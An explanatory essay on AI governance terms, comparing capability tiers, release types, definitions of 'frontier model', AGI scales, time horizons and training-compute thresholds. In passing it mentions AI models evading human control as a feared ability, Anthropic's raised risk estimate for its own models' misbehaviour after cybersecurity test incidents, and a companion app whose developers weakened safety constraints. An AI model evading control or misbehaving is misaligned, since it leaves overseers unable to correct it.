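# Capability Tiers and Release Types for AI Models, and the Case for Agreed Definitions

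## Models, systems and releases: the basic terms

Governments and AI companies sort AI models into categories and attach duties to each category. Capability tiers group models by what they can do. A company may decide, for instance, that a model able to help an amateur make a known chemical weapon needs protections that a weaker model does not. Release types group models by how the developer makes them available, whether to its own staff, to selected organisations, to anyone through a website, or as files that anyone can download. Both now appear in laws, company safety policies and voluntary pledges, and both depend on a few technical terms that engineers, lawyers and officials do not always use in the same way.

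### Weights, training and compute

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers and a specification, called the architecture, for computing with them. Most of the numbers are weights. Each weight sets the strength of a connection between two units in a neural network, a layered structure loosely inspired by the brain, and together the weights determine the model's output for a given input. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews existing definitions and adopts "trained parameters and their architecture" as its working definition of a model. "Parameters" is the general word for weights and the other numbers that training sets. The definition includes the architecture because weights can't compute anything on their own. Many arguments about release concern the weights because whoever holds them can run the model and alter it.

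Training sets the weights. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors in its output. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The best-known legal threshold for training compute, in the European Union, is 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations.

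Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data, which changes the model's weights. A developer might fine-tune a general model on a large collection of radiological images to make it better at reading scans, or on examples of polite refusals to make it safer. Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned its V3 model on reasoning text from another of its models, R1, for a reported $10,000 or so, not counting the cost of pre-training V3. Developers can therefore transfer ability from one model to another very cheaply, which complicates any rule that uses the size of a training run to estimate ability.

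A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, whereas a chess program can do only one. "Foundation model" means nearly the same thing. The category's boundary is somewhat blurry. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to a variety of tasks. The definition accompanying *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, instead covers a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A model like AlphaFold 3 may or may not meet that definition.

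### One chatbot, three changes

An AI system consists of one or more models together with an interface, a configuration and any other parts the developer has added. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access.

Claude Fable shows the difference, because the American company Anthropic sells the same weights in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable and Mythos as one underlying model. Fable is available to all users and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

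When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, software around the model sent higher-risk questions about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The chatbot was one system containing two models. If Anthropic replaced or removed this filter, a user who asked how to exploit a software flaw might get a very different answer, even though the models' weights would be the same. The "system prompt", the instructions placed before every conversation, is also part of the system around the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 reports that safety instructions in the system prompt on its website improved the handling of harmful requests.

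Now suppose that Anthropic leaves the filter alone and fine-tunes the weights. This changes the model itself, and the change carries over to every product built on those weights. Anthropic has outside evaluators test versions of its models with harmlessness training, without it, or both, and considers their findings when it assesses risks and makes launch decisions. Some fine-tuning methods freeze the original weights and add a small set of newly trained numbers, called an adapter. Sun and colleagues treat the adapter as part of the model because it adjusts the parameters and has no use by itself.

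The last change is to give the chatbot tools. Anthropic's model only outputs text, but developers can write software that reads some of this text as a command, carries it out (by searching the web or running a program, for example) and returns the result to the model as new input. The model's weights don't change, but a chatbot that could only describe a weakness in a program can now test it, read the error message and try again. The software around the model is called "scaffolding", and the model and scaffolding together are usually called an AI agent. The European Commission, the EU's executive, considers that an agent will typically be a system containing a general-purpose model, because an agent has some form of interface. The Commission says only "typically" because the AI Act doesn't define an agent.

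The boundary between a model and a system is sometimes unclear. Many filters, for example, are also trained and have their own weights. Sun and colleagues propose that trained parts form a single model when they produce one result together and cannot do so separately. Under this rule, a filter that can classify text on its own looks like a second model inside the system. It can also be unclear where data belongs. Sun and colleagues count training data as part of the model, because it shaped the weights, and count a database that the chatbot consults while running as part of the system.

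Courts and regulators have already had to decide whether a problem lay in a model or in the system built on it. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene materials for profit. The developers argued that the ability to write explicit text was inherent in the model and that their app had merely exposed it. The court held them responsible because of what they had done to the system, including changing the system prompt and weakening safety constraints. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over its use of personal data, then let it return once OpenAI had added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that this remedy applied to the service, while the data may already have influenced the model's weights.

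### Capability, availability, harm and duty

People often confuse four things when they call a model "high-risk", "frontier" or "open": what it can do, how its developer makes it available, how much harm is likely, and what the developer must do about it.

Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks something can perform, and how well, "in specific conditions". The conditions matter because a model with tools can do more than the same model without them, and a model behind a filter appears to do less. A statement about capability is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the set-up. Anthropic tests Mythos 5.1 to measure underlying ability and Fable 5.1 to learn what ordinary users will encounter. However, the system card describes the set-up inconsistently, with Mythos 5.1 having "more permissive safeguards" on one page and "no safeguards" on another.

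The AI Act largely separates the definition of a general-purpose model from how the model is made available. The definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", and the accompanying recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 97*, lists software libraries, programming interfaces, direct download and physical copies among the ways. However, there is an exception for models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It is also not always clear what has been made available to whom. Only vetted customers may use Mythos 5.1 directly, but every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and runs on Mythos 5.1.

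Harm depends on a model's abilities, how it is released, and other factors, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well their targets can defend themselves. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Fable and Mythos have the same weights, but Anthropic expects different harm from each, so it would not offer them to the same public. An estimate of harm can also change when a model's abilities and release do not. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from its models' own misbehaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

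A capability tier describes what a model can do, and a release type describes how people can get it. A legislature, a regulator or the developer itself may use either or both to set the developer's duties: testing, reporting, security and sometimes withholding the model. They normally do so because of expected harm, but they seldom measure that harm.

The EU's category of "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" shows how easily the four can be confused. The name refers to a harm, but the main test is the amount of training compute, used as a proxy for capability, and models in the category are subject to a list of duties. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" to mean the effects of widespread AI use on society as a whole, such as disruption of labour markets, and they warn readers that this differs from the EU's meaning.

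### How a category works in a rule

A category has no effect until a rule specifies a test, who applies it, what consequence follows, and how the category can be revised.

The EU's systemic-risk category has a test for membership, consequences for providers and a procedure for revision. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 (copy on PPC Land, 2025), a model is presumed to belong if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission may also designate models on other criteria. Autonomy and tool use are among the factors that can decide a designation. The provider (broadly, whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market) then has extra obligations, including model evaluations, reports of serious incidents and adequate cybersecurity. The Commission can change the compute threshold without sending the Act back through the full legislative procedure.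 It will probably need to, since the category is meant for the most advanced models of the day and the Commission expects the models in it to change over time.

Company policies have the same parts, but different parties fill the roles. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, sets a threshold called CB-1 for models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A higher threshold, CB-2, covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic writes the policy, can change it, and decides whether a model meets each threshold. It judged that Mythos 5.1 met the first and fell short of the second, "with some uncertainty", and it released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

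Two people with the same training records should get roughly the same number of operations, whatever they think about AI. They could easily disagree about whether a model meets the "meaningfully help" test, but that test is much more directly related to whether anyone gets hurt.

### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A rule is over-inclusive when it covers things it was not meant for, and under-inclusive when it misses things it was meant for. Suppose a town wants to keep fast cars off a narrow road and bans every vehicle with an engine larger than three litres. The ban is over-inclusive because it stops a slow old lorry, and under-inclusive because it allows a very fast electric car, which has no engine size to measure. Lowering the limit to two litres would stop more lorries but still no electric cars. A rule can therefore fail in both ways at once, and changing the threshold may not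 help if the rule measures the wrong thing.

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023) uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where what a rule names turns out to be a poor proxy for what its makers cared about. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", with an initial threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. As chips got faster, officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls may still have hurt American industry while becoming less effective at keeping computing power from adversaries. In another case, the Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s banned weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", but the Soviet Union developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them into orbit.

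Maas, drawing on the legal scholar Jonas Schuett, adds that besides avoiding both errors, a good legal definition should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible, and notes a further proposal that developers should be able to tell in advance, ideally before they build a model, whether a rule will cover it. These aims conflict with each other. The engine rule, for example, is precise and practicable, but it achieves this by measuring the wrong thing.

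A sound test can also fit badly if its readers understand it differently. Maas observes that courts in many jurisdictions interpret legal terms by their ordinary meaning, so a judge may not read "frontier AI" as a specialist would. Companies differ even over "model". OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" for GPT-4, whereas Google DeepMind kept the title "model card" for a Gemini 3 Pro document that also covers safety filters in the product. Sun and colleagues think that the exact line between model and system matters only so far as it prevents duties from being left with neither party, and that companies can draw their own lines by contract as long as someone identifiable bears each obligation. If they are right, a fair amount of disagreement over words may be harmless. Capability tiers and release types raise, on a larger scale, the same question of whether the legislators,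 regulators, company staff and judges who write and apply these tests mean the same things by them, and where it matters if they do not.

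## Ranking models by general ability: the frontier and fixed scales

A capability tier for AI models can be relative, containing the models near the best of the day, or absolute, containing every model above a fixed level of ability. A running club could choose its members in the same two ways. If it admits the ten fastest milers in the country, a runner can lose her place without slowing down, because others have sped up. If it admits anyone who runs a mile in under four minutes, she keeps her place, but the club may end up with hundreds of members if runners in general improve.

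"Frontier model" is usually a relative term. People who use it disagree about what a model has to be close to and whether it also has to be dangerous.

### Definitions of "frontier"

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, 24 researchers at universities, think tanks and AI companies gave an early definition of a frontier model (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023). They defined it as a highly capable foundation model that could have abilities dangerous enough "to pose severe risks to public safety". Their examples include helping a non-expert make a new biological weapon and evading human control. They wrote "could" because developers would need to take many of the proposed precautions before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous. They didn't think any model in use in 2023 had such abilities, but they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might. They also acknowledged that the definition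 was too imprecise for a regulation.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, defines frontier models by their capabilities relative to other models. Its launch announcement, *Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI launch Frontier Model Forum*, described them as large-scale models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this excludes every model on the market, because no existing model exceeds the most advanced ones. The current definition, in the Forum's *Our mission*, is looser. A general-purpose model has to outperform "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months", either on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk abilities. The Forum deliberately made the definition cover more than the current state of the art, to bring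 in more organisations that could contribute to its work. The definition uses the tests of high-risk abilities only to rank models, so a model doesn't have to reach any particular level of danger.

Governments adopted the term "frontier" at the first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain in November 2023, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration describes the frontier as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It also mentions "relevant specific narrow AI" that could cause harm. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed in Seoul in May 2024, use almost the same wording but omit narrow AI and the word "today's". Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act does not use the word "frontier". It defines "high-impact capabilities", which qualify a model for the Act's systemic-risk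 category, as those that match or exceed the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced general ...".

Only Anderljung and colleagues make danger a condition for every frontier model. The Bletchley Declaration makes it a condition only for narrow AI, and the other definitions just rank models. The table applies each definition to three hypothetical models.

| Definition | Is danger required? | Last year's best model, unchanged | Smaller model that equals today's best | Dangerous narrow biology model |
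|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Yes | In, if it could be dangerous | In, if it could be dangerous | Out |
| Forum, 2023 announcement | No | Out | Out | Out |
| Frontier Model Forum, current | No | In, until a better model has been out for a year | In | Out |
| Bletchley Declaration | For narrow AI only | Depends on the meaning of "today's" | In | Possibly in |
| Seoul commitments | No | Out | In | Out |
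| EU AI Act, Article 3(64) | No | Probably out | In | Out |

### Three hard cases

Under the Seoul wording, a model that led every ranking in late 2025 stops being a frontier model as soon as better models arrive, even if it has not changed and could still give a criminal the same help. There is some reason to reclassify it, because after a year of heavy use people know a lot more about what it can do. But learning that it can help someone make a weapon would be a poor reason to drop it from the category. Anderljung and colleagues avoid this problem. They expected that, once researchers had found models with dangerous abilities, regulators could identify other training runs likely to produce the same abilities, even if those runs fell short of the state of the art.

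The Bletchley wording is ambiguous about whether last year's best model counts as frontier. It doesn't count if "today's" means the day of reading, but if "today's" means November 2023, it does, along with what is by now a very large number of other models.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares successive versions of California's Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act (SB 1047), a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. The May 2024 version covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". Naming a year turns a relative tier into an absolute one, because the performance of 2024's best models is fixed. The drafters chose this test to widen the category, so that the bill would still cover equally capable models once developers learned to build them with less computing power. After complaints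 that the bill would stifle innovation, they replaced the test with a minimum training cost of $100 million, which narrowed the category.

A small model that performs as well as the best ones generally counts as frontier, because none of the definitions mentions size apart from the Forum's 2023 phrase "large-scale". This is an advantage over rules based on training compute. However, the definitions don't specify how close a "match" has to be, or on which tests.

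The Forum's current definition can also treat equally capable models differently when a small model only catches up with last year's best. Suppose the old leader came out 13 months ago and the first model to beat it came out ten months ago. The old leader still outperforms all other models that are at least a year old, so it qualifies, but a new small model with the same abilities fails because it doesn't outperform the old leader. This probably doesn't matter much for deciding who may join an industry body, but it would be a strange way to assign legal duties.

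The narrow biology model has a real precedent. Anderljung and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers had a drug-discovery system look for toxic molecules, and it found more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. They still exclude such models from "frontier AI" because they consider the harm intended, or at least foreseeable, and better suited to more targeted rules. They do include a foundation model that someone could fine-tune into a severe danger in one narrow field. The Forum, the Seoul signatories and the EU exclude narrow models simply because they aren't general.

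The Bletchley Declaration is the only one of these texts that might include the biology model, but its wording is hard to apply. It appears to require even a narrow model to match today's most advanced models, and it isn't clear what it would mean for a protein model to match a chatbot. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, dealt with the problem by giving models trained mainly on biological sequence data their own compute threshold, one-thousandth of the general one. A separate rule of this kind seems better than broadening the definition of "frontier".

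The case for a relative definition is that it keeps the category small. Michelle Lopes Maldonado argues in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that audits and reporting duties are a "compliance tax" when they apply to models that pose nothing like a catastrophic risk. She wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write and regularly update a definition that is based on the abilities relevant to the risks and covers relatively few models. A definition can do both only while few models have the dangerous abilities. If thirty models could help design a weapon, a category with fewer than thirty members would leave out some models with that ability.

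A relative tier is most useful for deciding which models to examine first, because the newest and most capable model is most likely to have abilities that nobody has seen before. The tier is a poor guide to when precautions can stop, since a model doesn't become safer when a more capable one is released.

### Should anyone say "frontier"?

Gina Helfrich, a philosopher, argued in *The Harms of Terminology* (2024) that people should reject the term "frontier AI", mainly because of its metaphor. In colonial history, settlers called land a frontier when they meant to take it, usually from people who already lived there. Applied to AI, the word casts companies as pioneers, and on this view that is one reason they helped to popularise it. Matthijs Maas, in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, gives a more general reason to take such complaints seriously: even apparently neutral terms bring analogies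 into policy debates and direct officials' attention to some features of a technology over others.

The best reply is that governance needs some name for these models. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends "frontier AI" as very helpful for discussing the most advanced models at a given moment, which are the subject of much AI governance work. It adds that governance shouldn't be limited to these models. This is a reason to keep the category, but it doesn't really answer Helfrich, since "most advanced models" would name the same category without the reference to pioneers. Her objection to the word is strong, but it does little to undermine the definitions. It may also have come too late, as California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, already uses "frontier model" as a legal term.

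### Levels of AGI

A fixed scale avoids the moving reference point by comparing models with people. The best-known example is *Levels of AGI*, which Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of the mental work that people can do. *Levels of AGI* classifies systems by performance, which has six levels, and by generality, which is either narrow or general. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes the definitions: performance is "the depth of an AI system's capabilities", meaning how it compares with human performance on a given task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level.

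| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | None with AI |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
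| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays Go | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None yet |

The examples come from the paper that defines the levels and date from 2023. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, report that general AI systems of around 2024 reached only level 1 on this scale. No outside body assigns the levels, and a company that sells AI models has an interest in how its own are rated. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several ways of defining AGI, objects that there is no fixed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks, and that both tasks remain tied to the company that wrote the scale.

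Generality is the weaker part of the grid. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to treating it as a yes-or-no property and propose five degrees, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" column between narrow and general.

A model's level also depends heavily on which tasks go on the list, because current models are much better at some tasks than others. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, finds that they usually match or beat skilled people on its coding and optimisation tasks. However, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, and that the models fell short of people at scoring philosophical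 arguments. These models could reach level 3 or higher on a list filled with programming tasks, but might stay at level 1 on a list filled with tasks that call for judgement.

Google DeepMind has partly conceded the point in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), its follow-up to *Levels of AGI*. The paper finds that existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. Assigning percentiles would require both that coverage and those comparisons. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) replaces levels with a single score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The score makes progress easy to see, but it still depends on a list of abilities that someone must choose and weight.

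### The OECD's indicators

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a slower and more independent procedure. It spent five years on its AI Capability Indicators; 32 experts wrote the technical report behind them and another 25 reviewed it. Six of the nine scales cover mental and social abilities: using language, dealing with other people, solving problems, being creative, thinking critically (including about one's own reasoning), and learning and remembering. The other three cover physical abilities: seeing, handling objects and controlling a robot.

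Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers abilities that AI systems have had for a long time, and at level 5 a system can replicate every aspect of the human ability. The OECD requires a system to show most of what a level describes "consistently and reliably", so an impressive demonstration isn't enough. It doesn't add the scales together, so a model can be rated strong in language and weak in planning without anyone having to decide how general it is.

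The experts put the best systems of the time at level 2 or 3 on every scale, with language at 3 and problem solving at 2. The OECD finalised these ratings in November 2024 and describes the scales as a beta version. Careful expert review is hard to keep current when AI systems change every few months. The ratings are now two years old and predate most of the models in this section, so they shouldn't be taken as a description of current AI.

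The indicators also serve a different purpose from the definitions of "frontier". A later OECD paper matches the nine scales to the requirements of occupations to estimate how exposed each job is to AI over the next five to ten years. A ministry of education may well want to know whether AI has reached level 4 in language, but a security agency would learn very little from that about whether a model can help someone culture a virus.

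### Time horizons

Levels divide a continuous range of ability into steps, and some researchers prefer to measure ability directly. METR introduced the best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time the task typically takes people. METR times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The hours are human working time, so a model with a ten-hour horizon may spend only a few minutes on a ten-hour task.

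Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. Growth used to be slower, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of around seven months for the original data from 2019 to 2025.

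Suppose a regulator divides this scale into tiers, each eight times as wide as the last: 1 to 8 hours, 8 to 64 hours, and 64 to 512 hours. Crossing a tier takes three doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, the best models would pass through one in about 11 months, compared with 21 months at the older rate. Starting from 27 hours, they would leave the middle tier in about four and a half months. Even a tier 64 times as wide would last only six doublings, or just under 22 months. Unless progress slows, any fixed set of tiers on this scale will need new ones on top fairly often, and the lower ones will fill up with ordinary products.

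Equal multiples of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty for AI barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI ability has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. If he is right, a regulator can still rank models, but "twice as capable" has no clear meaning, and the width of a tier is more or less a matter of convention.

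The position of any one model is also quite uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. But a systematic error as large as the differences between human testers would shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour estimate would then have a range of about 12 to 62 hours, which covers most of an eightfold tier. Human times are especially uncertain for long tasks. In January 2026, METR had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Time horizons are therefore better evidence of how fast the frontier is moving than of which tier a particular model belongs in.

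Some critics doubt that the horizons describe real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with internal data from OpenAI and Google on tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Horizons estimated on METR's scale were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The estimates were converted from scores on another index, not measured by METR, so the exact ratios aren't very reliable. It is still believable that horizons are shorter on real research, which is messier than tasks with checkable answers. A horizon of 27 hours applies to a model on a particular kind of task, so a rule that used it would have to name the tasks.

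### How far behind is an open model?

A relative tier needs a way to measure distance from the best model, and several people have tried to do this for open-weight models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind by this method. The leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows by one day every day until a better open model appears, so any such figure needs a date attached.

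The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index of hacking and defensive skills from the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight model on that index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported the result in October, before Kimi's weights were public, so timing may explain some of the difference from Raschka's three months.

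Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, gives better evidence that the measure matters, having kept the method constant and changed only the test. On one Artificial Analysis index, the gap had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. Across 18 separate benchmarks, the average gap had barely changed from just under five months. Dborin, who works for an AI company, was half joking about the date, but it is also the day on which Raschka found a gap of 93 days on a related index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an estimate of 4.4 months, based on METR's time horizons.

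Even which model ranks first depends on the index. In October, Mantell and Stewart ranked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra joint first on Epoch's general index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's index. Mozilla points out that Artificial Analysis scores some closed products, including Fable 5, as complete systems with fallback models, so the index may compare one company's system with another's model alone. All of these comparisons also leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which would make the true gap larger.

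Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo both scored higher on Raschka's index than any model that had been out for a year, so both are frontier models by the Forum's current definition. The Seoul wording requires a model to match the most advanced ones. Kimi's score of 337 presumably doesn't match Claude Fable 5.2's 368, but the signatories never defined how close a model has to come.

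## Training compute as a stand-in for capability

A model's abilities can't be tested until the model exists, and by then someone could steal or leak its weights. Regulators who want earlier notice mostly rely on training compute, the number of operations used to train the model. Heim and Koessler (2024) explain why in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Developers can also estimate compute before training starts, because they plan such expensive runs in detail, and very large runs are hard to hide.

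A rough calculation shows how hard it would be to hide a large training run. One Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, can perform at most about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, and chips in large training runs reach perhaps 20% to 60% of their maximum. At 40%, a run of 10^25 operations would occupy 10,000 A100s for about three months. Newer chips are several times faster, but whoever rents them out would still notice a run of this size, and could confirm the total number of operations without seeing the developer's data or code.

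A large training run is hard to hide from an inspector, but governments don't yet make use of this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the existing regimes it reviews all rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

The evidence that compute tracks capability is strongest for similar models released around the same time. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, compares eight Llama 3 language models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months of 2024. Meta's methods probably changed little in that time, so most of the difference in the models' benchmark scores should come from compute. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, scored at least as well as the Llama trend predicted.

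### The formula and two examples

A common approximation for training compute is

C = 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a word or part of a word. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. It then works out how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more.

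In a dense model, every token passes through all the parameters. With 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is close to the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Epoch AI puts at 3.8 × 10^25. A sparse model sends each token through only some of its parameters. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which are the figures for DeepSeek-V3, the formula gives

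6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Line | Where it appears | Dense model | Sparse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | European Commission's rough sign that a model is general-purpose; 2023 US order's line for biology models | 360 times the line | 33 times the line |
| 10^25 | EU systemic-risk category | 3.6 times the line | A third of the line |
| 10^26 | 2023 US order; California, New York and Illinois laws | About a third of the line | A thirtieth of the line |

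The two models were trained on almost the same amount of text, but the sparse one needs only about one-eleventh of the compute. N should count only the active parameters, because the others do no arithmetic for a given token. Using DeepSeek-V3's total of 671 billion parameters instead would give about 6 × 10^25 and put the model well above the European line.

### Where 10^26 came from

The 10^26 figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Companies had to tell the government about models trained with more compute than this, report how they protected the weights, and share the results of safety tests. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the number as a placeholder because it applied only until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions.

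The order didn't explain why it chose 10^26. Heim and Koessler infer that its drafters wanted to cover future models, because as of July 2024 no developer had officially reported training a model with that much compute. On their reading, the US threshold was set just above the frontier, where new models might have unpredictable dangerous abilities, while the EU's also covered models already at the frontier. The Center for Data Innovation objects that 10^26 has no strong technical basis. Both seem right, since there was a sensible reason to set the threshold somewhat above existing models, but no evidence that danger begins at 10^26 rather than at, say, 4 × 10^25.

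The figure stayed in use after the order ended. In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) described it as a standard that had "emerged", and three American states now use it. Copying the figure makes it easier to comply with all of the states' laws at once, but it doesn't add to the evidence for the figure.

### How many models are above each line

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it thought were below that threshold but could not rule out. It rated only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. Where developers published too little, Epoch often estimated compute from benchmark scores, using models with known compute as a guide. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model trained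 with 10^25 FLOP could easily be estimated at 4.5 × 10^24 or 2.2 × 10^25. The method also assumes that compute predicts capability, so its estimates can't be used as evidence that it does.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts at least 324 models, as of May 2025, that were probably trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. It names xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its dataset above 10^26 FLOP.

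The same report forecasts how many more will follow. Epoch projected the largest training run of each year from investment in chips, the performance that a dollar buys, and how long runs last. It then assumed that other models would be spread out below the largest run roughly as they have been since 2010, adjusting somewhat for how many developers keep up with the leader. Finally, it projected the total number of models per year, drew that many at random from the distribution, and counted how many were above each threshold. The table shows the results for 10^26.

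| Models above 10^26 by | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the median scenario, the compute used for the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. In the conservative scenario, investment levels off and the largest cluster of chips in 2030 costs $30 billion, compared with about $1 trillion in the aggressive scenario.

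These counts are probably too low for a regulator's purposes, because Epoch includes only "notable" models, such as highly cited models, widely used models or the best of their time. It also counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because R1 is V3 with further training. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) separately forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European line of 10^25 by the end of 2028.

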